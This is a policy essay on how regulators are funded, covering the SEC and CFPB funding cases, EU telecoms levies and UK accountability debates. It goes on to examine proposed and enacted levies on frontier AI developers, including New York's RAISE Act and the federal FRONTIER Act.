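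In June 2011 the US House Appropriations Committee objected to the SEC's reserve fund because it thought the reserve would in effect be a "slush fund" for programmes that Congress had not approved (Hamilton, 2011, *House Financial Services Appropriations Bill Would Eliminate SEC Reserve Fund*). The committee's bill would have barred money for the reserve and required the SEC and other agencies to report their unspent balances every quarter. It would also have required the CFPB to seek an appropriation every year from 2013.

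The label was unfair to such a small reserve, especially because the SEC had to tell Congress within ten days how much it had committed and why. The objection is stronger against an agency that gets all its money this way, because it could start a large programme that legislators would have refused. The quarterly reports were the best idea in the bill, because they would have let Congress see the unspent money without giving it control over that money.

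Opponents of self-funding also worried that an SEC that kept its penalties would seek the largest possible fines. Luis Aguilar, an SEC commissioner who supported self-funding, wanted the agency to keep only its fees, according to Going Concern. His proposal addresses the concern well, because the incentive comes from the fines rather than from the lack of a yearly vote.

The yearly budget vote may also serve big political donors. Going Concern quotes an unnamed former chairman who doubted that Congress would ever let the SEC fund itself. He said that when big donors ask legislators to stop the SEC, "the power of the purse is critical to them". This is one insider's opinion, but if he is right, the vote makes the SEC partly accountable to the firms it regulates.

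### Long-term commitment and the example of central banks

Legislatures sometimes have good reason to give up a power. A water company recovers the cost of a reservoir over decades, so it will invest less if it expects ministers to force prices down before every election. Stuart Hudson, a former official at two British regulators, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that moving decisions beyond direct political control was "unusual" in a democracy. He said governments normally did it to provide long-term stability and to protect ministers from industry lobbying. The argument for stability extends to budgets, because a regulator that might lose a third of its staff next year can't make a convincing ten-year commitment.

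Central banks are the usual precedent for a budget outside annual legislative control. The Federal Reserve gets its money outside the congressional appropriations process, as Sidley's *US Supreme Court Rejects Existential Threat to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024) notes. A government that controlled the central bank's budget could press it to cut interest rates before an election, with the inflation coming later. Most democracies accept that elected politicians should not be able to do this.

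The central bank precedent shows that a democracy can accept an agency that funds itself, but it doesn't transfer easily to most regulators. Anyone can check the inflation rate every month, but it is much harder to tell whether a safety regulator has prevented accidents or a consumer regulator has investigated the right firms. Agencies need more outside scrutiny when their results are harder to measure.

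### The Supreme Court's test for an appropriation

In the United States, this argument reached the Supreme Court through a dispute about payday loans. Lenders' trade associations challenged a CFPB rule on high-interest consumer loans, arguing in part that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed about the funding. It held that the Appropriations Clause requires both chambers of Congress to approve an agency's funding periodically, so that either can block the money by doing nothing.

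The Fifth Circuit also threw out the rule because the bureau had written it while receiving the money. Companies could have used the same reasoning to attack the CFPB's other rules. A decision against the bureau could also have undermined other financial regulators with some control over their own budgets, according to The Washington Times (2024).

On 16 May 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. According to the official summary in Justia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The CFPB's statute met both conditions by naming the Federal Reserve's earnings as the source and the bureau's duties as the purpose. It also capped the amount.

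Thomas relied on the Constitution's text and on early practice. The Constitution limits appropriations for an army to two years but sets no time limit for anything else. The first Congress let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves indefinitely from the money they collected. These examples suggest that an agency funded by industry fees has a stronger case than the CFPB, which the central bank funds.

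The lenders objected that the bureau chose how much to take. Thomas answered that early Congresses often appropriated "sums not exceeding" a certain figure and let the executive decide how much to spend. The lenders also warned that if this funding was lawful, Congress could give every civilian agency the same freedom. The majority did not deny this, but held that the Appropriations Clause requires only a law that identifies the source of the money and the purpose of the spending, and that Congress's power over money does not depend on that clause alone.

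Justice Elena Kagan added that Congress had funded agencies in similar ways throughout American history, in an opinion joined by three other justices in the majority, according to Mayer Brown (2024). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that Congress had wanted to protect the bureau from the risk of powerful firms "capturing" the appropriations process, as Howe reported. The former chairman had much the same worry. Jackson thought judges should not second-guess Congress's choice.

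Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the CFPB ruling had turned the Appropriations Clause into a "minor vestige", according to The Hill's *Gorsuch, Alito break from conservatives on CFPB ruling*. He said it let a powerful agency "bankroll its own agenda without any congressional control or oversight", as quoted by Law & Crime. He also rejected the comparison with the Customs Service and the Post Office because those agencies had more limited functions, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Upholds Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Thomas replied that Alito never offered a competing definition of an appropriation, as Law Dork reported.

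Thomas has the better legal argument, because it is hard to find a general requirement to renew funding regularly in a Constitution that imposes one only for armies. Alito is right that the early agencies are a weak guide to whether such an arrangement is wise today, since customs officers collected duties that Congress had set, whereas the CFPB writes rules for an entire industry. But his claim that Congress had no control went too far. Congress almost halved the bureau's funding cap the following year, and the bureau's leaders have since asked for much less money than the law allows, which is the opposite of the abuse he feared.

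The decision leaves several questions open:

- The CFPB's statute had a cap, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress could let an agency take an unlimited sum. The Post Office example suggests that it could, at least for an agency that spends its own fees.
- The Court did not settle what happens when the named source runs dry, which became the later dispute over "combined earnings".
- A law can be a valid appropriation and still give an agency too much freedom to decide what firms pay. That is a question about the power to tax.

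### When does a fee become a tax?

A fee, in the narrow legal sense, pays for something that the payer receives, such as a licence, while a tax raises money for the public. A regulatory levy is somewhere in between, because ferry companies, for example, pay for inspections that benefit passengers more than the companies. The difference affects who may impose the charge, since legislatures usually keep the power to tax for themselves but often let agencies set fees. It also affects how large the charge can be, since a fee should not exceed the cost or value of what it pays for, while a tax can be as high as the legislature likes.

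In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the US Supreme Court considered whether the Federal Communications Commission could use a general law on fees to recover its costs by charging cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber. The Court read that law to allow charges only for the value a company received. Making companies pay for benefits to the public would have looked like a tax, and the judges did not want to assume that Congress had handed over the power to tax. An agency therefore can't safely base an industry-wide levy on a vague power to charge fees.

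Congress can create an industry levy itself. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a charge on pipeline operators that paid for the federal pipeline safety programme. Congress had specified who would pay and had limited the total to 105% of the programme's appropriation. The Court said Congress had given officials enough guidance, whether the charge was a fee or a tax. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld compulsory payments by phone companies even though the statute set no numerical ceiling. Ceilings are still useful because they make a levy harder to challenge in court and reassure the firms that pay it.

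EU law has put a stricter limit on the size of telecoms charges. Under a 2002 directive reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-240/15, ISTAT*, the total could cover only the administrative costs of regulation. The regulator had to divide the total among firms in an objective, transparent and proportionate way, publish its costs and income each year, and adjust for any difference between the two. Brazil's electricity charge would break this rule because it was due to raise more than three times what the regulator could spend.

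The limit on the total doesn't mean that each firm must receive a service in return. In a 2016 case about DHL's Austrian business, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may make all postal companies help pay for their regulator, including those that play no part in the universal service, the basic mail delivery that the law guarantees to everyone (New Law Journal, *DHL Express (Austria) GmbH v Post-Control-Kommission and another*, 2016).

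A cost limit gives the regulator some protection, because a finance ministry can't use the levy to raise a surplus for other purposes. However, the ministry can still decide that the regulator's costs are too high.

### Italy cuts a regulator that operators pay for

AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, tested whether EU law prevents such cuts. According to Di Donato (2015), a budget law meant to contain public spending made the firms AGCOM regulated pay its running costs from 2007. A 2009 law then required independent authorities to follow general public finance rules, including spending limits, even though the state budget no longer covered AGCOM's running costs.

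AGCOM challenged ISTAT, the national statistics office, in court for putting it on the official list of public bodies. A court in Rome rejected the challenge in June 2013, according to AGCOM's *Delibera 462/15/CONS* (2015). On appeal, Italy's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a country could apply spending cuts to a regulator that EU law required to be impartial and that operators largely funded.

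AGCOM argued that the cuts had taken away the financial and organisational freedom it needed, and that it should have the same wide discretion as the Bank of Italy. According to EU Law Radar, it also said that depending on operators' money made it harder to act against them. That argument fits poorly with the others, because if operators' money compromises a regulator, public funding would make more sense than letting it spend more of that money.

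On 28 July 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's telecoms directives did not prevent Italy from applying its general spending limits to AGCOM, which remained part of the public sector even though industry funded it. But under the same EU rules, telecoms regulators should have all the staff, expertise and money they need to do their work. A government could still break EU law by cutting a regulator's budget so deeply that it couldn't do its job. Proving this could be difficult, because the regulator would presumably have to name the duties it had stopped performing, and few regulators like to admit such failures.

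Italy had some reason to want control over the budgets of its independent authorities. Running costs and staff at some of them grew by more than 50% between 2002 and 2010, and new duties did not always explain the growth, according to FIRSTonline's *Il finanziamento delle Autorità indipendenti* (2011). The authorities may still have needed the money.

Article 9 of *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires EU countries to give telecoms regulators separate, published budgets, freedom in how they use them, and adequate money and staff. This freedom does not prevent supervision or control under national constitutional law. A telecoms regulator can therefore demand enough money to do its work, but the directive does not protect it from every cut.

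EU law protects data protection authorities more strongly, because it requires them to act "with complete independence". By 2014, the Court of Justice had found Germany, Austria and Hungary in breach of that requirement (Peers, 2014). Hungary had ended its supervisor's term early when it replaced the post with a new body. These cases concerned supervision and job security more than money, but they show how much a regulator's position depends on the wording of its own sector's law. A regulator in a sector without such a law can't rely on this protection.

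### What can replace the yearly vote?

A yearly vote doesn't guarantee close scrutiny of a regulator. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee found in 2024 that Parliament mostly scrutinised regulators in response to events rather than routinely. Draft research by the Institute for Government, a think tank, found that 36 of 116 statutory regulators gave no evidence to a parliamentary committee between 2020 and 2023. The Lords committee had examined only seven regulators in three years, out of about 90 on the official count. Michael Gibbons, who works for an energy investment fund, told the committee that government departments concentrated on regulators' budgets and finances, and that this alone was not satisfactory accountability.

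Legislatures have several other controls, each of which does part of the work of an annual vote.

| Control | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Checks whether the regulator spent its money lawfully and well | Comes after the money has gone |
| Published budgets and accounts | Lets firms and the public compare charges with costs | Achieves little if nobody reads them |
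| Consultation on the budget | Gives payers a chance to point out waste | Payers may also want a weaker regulator |
| A spending cap for several years | Limits growth but lets the regulator plan | Whoever sets the cap can lower it |
| A fixed review date | Makes the legislature reconsider the arrangement | Gives firms leverage if the levy expires |

Audit is the most useful of these for finding waste, but the head of Britain's National Audit Office told the Lords committee that the office lacked the resources to examine each major regulator every three years. The committee therefore proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance, which would report to Parliament and help its committees question regulators regularly. Charles Randell, a former chair of the Financial Conduct Authority, doubted that another layer of accountability would improve that regulator's work. In *House of Lords report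 provides clear direction for regulatory reform*, written for the Institute for Government, Bishop agreed with the committee's diagnosis but thought some of its proposals needed more detail.

The government has not adopted the committee's proposal for an independent oversight body. In September 2024 a minister told the Lords that the planned Regulatory Innovation Office would not be that body, according to Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024).

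A cheaper option is for a legislative committee to place its own advisers inside the regulator. The House of Commons Treasury Committee did this in 2011 and 2013 at the Financial Services Authority, then the main financial regulator, while the authority wrote reports on two failed banks. The advisers could see the relevant papers, question staff and read drafts. Legislators probably learn more about a regulator this way than by debating whether its budget should rise by 3% or 5%, though a committee could only do it occasionally.

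Consultation needs more care because the firms that pay a levy have the time and motive to take part. The Lords committee found that consumers and workers often struggled to be heard by regulators, and suggested that the government consider giving more sectors an independent consumer advocate by law. An advocate who could see the draft budget might point out inspection cuts that the paying firms would gladly accept.

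The committee also found that regulators' independence varied considerably in practice. Marcus Bokkerink, who chaired the Competition and Markets Authority, told it that government funding did not affect his agency's independence. Randell disagreed about regulators in general, saying ministers could in effect "starve" bodies such as the Environment Agency. The committee agreed with Randell on funding but was also worried about appointments. In 2018 and 2022, the government appointed chairs of the Charity Commission whom the relevant Commons committee had declined to endorse. A levy would not have prevented that, so the law governing a regulator needs to cover appointments as well as funding.

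The National Audit Office's funding suggests a way to set a regulator's budget without a minister. A cross-party group of MPs decides how much the office gets each year, and it considers the Treasury's advice but doesn't have to follow it. A similar group could set a regulator's cap for several years at a time, after hearing from the regulator's auditor, the firms that fund it and the public. The governing party might still dominate the group, but it would have to argue for a cut in front of its opponents.

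A review date works best if the levy continues when nobody acts. Suppose the Ferry Safety Office's law requires a review every five years but keeps the levy at its current level, adjusted for inflation, until the legislature changes it. Legislators could question the Office and propose a cut at each review, and ferry companies couldn't use an approaching deadline to extract concessions. However, a single chamber could no longer stop the funding by refusing to act, and none of the other controls would restore that power.

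## How are AI safety bodies funded, and which developer levies exist?

Taxpayers fund the main AI safety bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and the companies that build the most advanced models pay them no levy. From 1 January 2027, however, New York will require the largest developers to pay for a state office that oversees them. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have given a national body its own fees and the power to spend them, but its sponsors left that power out of the bill they introduced seven weeks later.

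### Three bodies on public budgets

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and researches their risks. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds it with public money. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its department's budget follows the multi-year Spending Review, so the institute's funding is more predictable than that of a body that needs a new vote every year. But no act of Parliament established the institute, so ministers could shrink or close it without Parliament having to repeal a law.

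The EU AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It is part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025 and gets its money from the EU budget. The AI Act charges model developers no annual supervisory fee. If OpenAI makes a profit, it may have to pay the Commission for supervising ChatGPT as a very large service under the Digital Services Act, but it pays no fee for supervision of the models that run ChatGPT. The AI Office can't use the Digital Services Act fees, because that act reserves them for supervising platforms.

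The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and helps write voluntary standards. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than 0.5% of the SEC's budget for the same year, and a small fraction of what the British institute gets.

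CAISI has little legal protection. The executive branch created it, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, reports that NIST would dismiss about 500 probationary employees raised fears that it would lose many staff. Fee income might not have protected those jobs, because the pressure came from a general drive to cut the federal workforce, as it did at the SEC.

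### A permanent centre without a settled budget

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would establish the centre in law, as the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) announced. The bill, H.R. 9363, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation sets how much appropriators may provide later but doesn't supply any money, so Congress could pass the bill and still give the centre $10 million or nothing.

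Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who leads the bill, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to risk the bill's progress. Roll Call reports that Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget, since a body can have money for posts and still need someone else's permission to create them, as India's telecoms regulator has.

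According to the House Science Committee, members approved amendments that add to the centre's work, covering standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and research into explaining how models behave. The centre could therefore end up with more duties but without the money its sponsor thought it needed for the original ones.

The bill would still be an improvement, because a commerce secretary can abolish an office that exists only by executive decision but could not lawfully abolish one that a statute requires. The secretary could, however, run the required office with very few people, as the CFPB's leaders have tried to do.

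### Who would control the developers' money?

American legislators have drafted at least four charges on frontier AI developers since 2024, but only New York's has become law. The table compares these charges on the four decisions that determine how exposed a levy is to politicians.

| Scheme | Who sets the total | Who collects | Who holds the money | Who permits spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | The department, from its costs | The department | The law names no account | The state legislature |
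| Federal draft, June 2026 | CAISI's director, up to cost | CAISI | A separate Treasury account | Nobody, once the law has passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A Commerce Department official, for registration costs only | The same official | The bill names no account | Congress |
| Early versions of California's SB 1047, 2024 | A new state division, up to cost | The division | A dedicated state fund | The state legislature |

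Three of the four would leave a legislature in charge of spending.

### New York's assessment

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will receive and review the reports.

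Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes developers pay for that office. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The department charges developers "pro rata shares" of its operating expenses for administering the law, including "all direct and indirect costs". This is a broad form of cost recovery, because developers could have to pay for part of the department's rent and legal staff as well as for the people who read their reports.

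Pro rata means in proportion, but the section does not specify in proportion to what. The office could divide the bill by revenue or computing power, or charge each company equally. Another section lets the office write rules to implement the law, so it can presumably choose the formula, but its choice also gives developers something to sue over. TikTok and Meta won their cases against the European Commission because the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal document. New York could lower the risk of a similar case by adopting its formula through a formal rule before it sends bills.

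Each company's share will depend heavily on the number of payers because so few companies qualify. If the office costs $6 million a year and six developers share it equally, each pays $1 million. If one stops operating frontier models in New York, the other five pay $1.2 million each. The office's income stays the same, as it should under cost recovery, but every departure makes the remaining companies more likely to complain. Even a company at the $500 million revenue threshold could easily afford $1.2 million, which is 0.24% of its revenue.

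The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue and sales outside New York. A small laboratory owned by a large company therefore qualifies, while an independent start-up with an equally powerful model pays nothing until its revenue passes the threshold. The start-up would still have to report serious incidents if its model were large enough, and the bigger companies would pay for the office to review those reports.

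A developer that refused to pay would breach the ban on operating, which is a strong sanction on paper, but the financial penalties in the same section are weaker. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. For unpaid assessments, the office can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which might mean that a late payer owes double or only that the office can collect the original debt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but those penalties cover failures such as missing documents and unreported incidents, not unpaid assessments.

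The law also doesn't give the office power to spend the money. New York's constitution forbids payments from the state treasury, or from funds the state manages, without an appropriation. Section 1428 doesn't provide an appropriation or reserve an account for the office, so the office will presumably need a line in the state budget. That would put it in much the same position as the SEC.

Cutting the office's budget would likewise save money for the industry but not for taxpayers, so it would appeal more to a governor who wanted looser oversight of AI than to one looking for savings. The governor also appoints the superintendent who runs the department.

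The office can also expand its own workload by requiring additional reports if it decides they would help with safety and transparency. Developers would then pay for the staff to handle them. An ambitious superintendent could build a capable regulator this way, provided the legislature allowed the spending. From January 2028, the office must publish an annual report on incidents and recommend changes to the law. The report would be a natural place to publish the office's costs, but the law doesn't require that.

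### The federal draft that let the regulator spend its fees

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 to 2029, five times the yearly figure in H.R. 9363. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to large frontier developers, using the same $500 million revenue threshold as New York, and to the licensed auditors who would inspect them.

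Under the fee clause, CAISI's director would set fees by a formal rule, after public comment, to cover the centre's costs and no more. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation", so unspent money would remain available in later years.

Those words would have given CAISI something the SEC asked for in 2010 but Congress refused. They would also have let CAISI use its fees during a government shutdown, when the SEC can't use its own. If appropriators had given the centre $10 million and it needed $100 million, the director could have raised the other $90 million from developers and auditors.

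The draft also had weaknesses. Its fee clause said "may", so a director who wanted a small centre could have charged nothing. The commerce secretary would have appointed the director, without a Senate vote, as well as the staff. Even the CFPB's stronger legal guarantee did not stop its director from requesting no money. Consumer groups or states could not have forced CAISI to collect fees, because the draft did not require it to.

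The whole section on CAISI, including the account and the power to charge fees, would also have expired three years after becoming law. Writing a rule on fees could easily have taken most of the first year, so the centre might have had only two years of fee income before it needed Congress to renew the section. Developers could have used that deadline to ask for concessions, as drug companies do in their talks with the FDA. The draft had no provision for money left in the account when the section expired, so the director would have had a reason to keep the reserve small.

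The draft also left the fees subject to the White House's control over when agencies may spend their money, whereas the CFPB's law exempts its funds from that control. The fees weren't exempt from automatic spending cuts either, so CAISI could have lost the use of some of its fees, as the US patent office did in 2013.

Developers' fees could have covered an unusually wide range of work. Besides testing American models, CAISI would have assessed foreign competitors' systems, helped to set international standards and listed occupations that needed more trained workers. An American developer might reasonably object to paying for a study of its Chinese rivals, which benefits the public much more than the developer. Congress can probably impose such a charge if it does so clearly, as it did for pipeline safety, but a narrower list of costs would be easier to defend politically.

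The draft also did not fully work out how fees and public money would combine. It limited fees to the centre's costs but did not specify whether the director had to subtract any appropriation first. If costs were $100 million and Congress provided $40 million, the sensible reading is that fees should raise only $60 million. Unlike the law on drug fees, the draft set no minimum for public funding, so appropriators could have provided nothing on the grounds that developers were already paying.

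### What survived in the FRONTIER Act

The draft was a single 269-page bill that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four other members on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The duty to license auditors and oversee developers moved from CAISI's director to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

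The fee shrank to almost nothing in the process. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large frontier developers must register every year and pay fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". That subsection covers only registration, which a few officials could probably handle part-time. The under secretary must collect a form with each company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and publish a list of the companies that have filed.

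The expensive work is elsewhere in the bill:

- Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the under secretary must write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for licensing auditors.
- The under secretary must review every incident report that a developer submits.
- When an official challenges what a developer has blacked out in a published assessment, the under secretary must decide the dispute within 30 days.
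- The commerce secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer applies for a hearing, the secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days, and has to prove that the evidence supports the order.

No fee pays for this, and the bill authorises no other money for it. If the secretary suspended a model that earned billions, its developer would contest the evidence with excellent lawyers and the best knowledge of the system. The Commerce Department would have to fight that case with whatever staff Congress had chosen to fund.

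Even the registration fee may never reach the under secretary. Federal officials normally have to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury, and nobody can spend it without an appropriation. The FRONTIER Act has no clause to change that, so the fee would reimburse the government for the register without guaranteeing the under secretary the money to run it.

It is not clear why the draft's spending clause was dropped. One guess is that the clause made the bill harder to pass. House rules allow members to object when a committee other than Appropriations reports a bill that provides money, and a power to spend fees "without further appropriation" could fall under that rule. Leaders of the committees that control spending objected to a similar plan for the patent office in 2011. Another possibility is that dividing the draft among committees separated CAISI's budget from the duties it was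 meant to fund.

The FRONTIER Act has some advantages over the draft. It has no expiry date, and its penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's, would clearly apply to unpaid fees. It also defines a large frontier developer as a company that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would cover well-funded laboratories that have few customers so far, which New York's revenue test excludes.

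However, the under secretary could only raise these thresholds. The bill requires them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, so a large increase would be open to challenge. Still, an administration that disliked the law could use this power to exempt some companies from both the fee and the rules without a vote in Congress.

### A federal law could empty New York's levy

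The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what New York's office will do. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of New York, California and Illinois would be "federalized".

New York's levy recovers the cost of administering the RAISE Act's obligations. If federal law removed those obligations, the office would have very little to administer and so very little to charge for. It would lose nearly all its income even if the levy stayed in force and nobody cut its budget. New York could argue from the word "new" that its law should survive because it came first, but the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as from adopting them.

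The immediate threat is limited because Congress has moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. No bill from the package had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", said that day that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again just as New York's law takes effect.

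### California's abandoned division and the drug-fee model

California considered a levy two years before New York adopted one. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' safety certifications. The division could have charged fees up to its reasonable costs and put them in a ring-fenced fund. But it could have spent the money only after the legislature appropriated it, an arrangement like the US patent office's after the 2011 reform.

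Wiener dropped the division in August 2024, in amendments that responded partly to criticism from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had objected to a new agency with broad powers over developers. The fee appears to have been dropped because the division was removed, and there is little sign that the fee's cost was the main problem. The amended bill kept a smaller board inside an existing agency, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. California's later frontier law, SB 53 of 2025, requires developers to publish safety information but does not charge them a levy.

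This history suggests that developers may object more to being regulated than to paying for the regulator. A few million dollars is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, and it has far more at stake in whether the regulator can block or delay a model. If so, a legislature could probably get a levy accepted fairly easily once it has won the argument about what the regulator should do, and a lower fee would not win developers over.

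ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on the most powerful AI systems, has proposed fees modelled on those that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies. Those fees have paid for a large expert staff. But a copy of the FDA's system would need permission from Congress each year to collect the fees, and it would let developers renegotiate the regulator's goals whenever the fees were due to expire. A handful of AI developers would have even more weight in those talks than dozens of drug companies do. The proposal would work better if a legislature copied the product fees but left out the expiry date.

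### Paying an auditor is different from paying a regulator

Illinois's 2026 law requires developers to pay private auditors directly, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The Act would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed auditor to assess whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months.

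None of this money passes through the government, so a legislature can't cut or divert it, and the audits could continue through a government shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would probably spend far more on these private auditors than on registration.

Because the developer chooses the auditor, an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports may struggle to find its next client, much as a bank supervisor may worry about banks moving to a rival. The U.S. House of Representatives bill tries to limit this pressure. For the yearly check, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the result. A licensed auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate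 fix. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the auditors are.

These are sensible rules, but the threat of losing a licence works only if someone in government is checking the auditors. The bill also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason for them to be careful. In US financial auditing, the PCAOB provides this kind of public check, and listed companies pay for it separately from their own audits. The FRONTIER Act adopts a similar system of private auditing but includes no fee to pay for public oversight of the auditors.

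The June draft did include such a fee, letting CAISI charge both developers and licensed auditors for its work. Auditors would presumably have passed their share on to developers through higher prices. The draft did not specify how to split the cost between the two groups. A high licence fee could have kept small specialist auditors out of a market that needs them.

A shortage of public money could prevent the private assessments from starting. The June draft required large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's enactment. Under the FRONTIER Act, that year begins only when the under secretary first licenses an auditor with capacity for the work. An under secretary who lacked the money to review applications, or didn't want to approve any, could delay the assessments indefinitely.

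## Should an AI levy be based on revenue, computing power or cost?

The June 2026 federal draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, a small sum next to AI developers' revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year by late September 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* from unnamed sources. Anthropic was on course to exceed $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Both figures are unaudited run rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year. A $100 million levy would take about 0.07% of the two combined:

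$100 million ÷ ($70 billion + $65 billion) = 0.074%

The largest developers could afford that under any formula. The choice matters more for how steady the regulator's income is and how easily companies or politicians can find fault with the levy.

A legislature could charge a percentage of AI revenue, charge a fee for the computing power developers use to train models, or divide the regulator's cost into equal or weighted shares.

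### How four developers would split $100 million

The table shows four invented developers with combined AI revenue of $200 billion. Together they use 2 × 10^27 operations (individual calculations by chips) to train models each year. The bills are in millions of dollars. The weighted shares count each company with more than $5 billion in AI revenue three times and the laboratory once.

| Developer | AI revenue ($ billion) | Training compute (10^26 operations) | Bill by revenue | Bill by compute | Equal shares | Weighted shares |
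|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 90 | 6 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Coding company | 70 | 4 | 35 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Search and advertising group | 38 | 7 | 19 | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| Open-model laboratory | 2 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 25 | 10 |

The laboratory, which gives its models away, pays between $1 million and $25 million. An equal share would cost it 1.25% of its revenue, compared with about 0.03% for the chatbot company. The search group would prefer a revenue charge because it trains large models but earns most of its money from advertising.

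A levy on revenue or computing power can charge a fixed rate, here 0.05% of revenue or $5 million per 10^26 operations, or it can be set to recover the regulator's costs. The choice between revenue and computing power therefore does not determine how much the levy raises in total.

### Revenue is easy to find but hard to compare

Every company already counts its revenue, but AI companies don't all count it the same way. When a customer spends $100 on AI through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. That share was 20 cents in the dollar, according to *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026). With a levy of 0.07% of revenue, Anthropic would owe 7 cents on the $100 sale and OpenAI would owe 1.4 cents.

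Accounting rules allow a company to count cloud sales in full or count only its own share, depending on which company controls the sale. According to Albergotti, counting them in full would add as much as $8 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue. An $8 billion increase would raise its levy by nearly $6 million. A source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would fall by 6% to 10% if it counted only its own share.

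A levy law should therefore include its own definition of revenue. It could count whatever the final customer pays, regardless of how the developer reports the sale. If the cloud company also pays the levy, the law would need to exclude that company's share of the sale, or the regulator would charge the levy twice on the same money.

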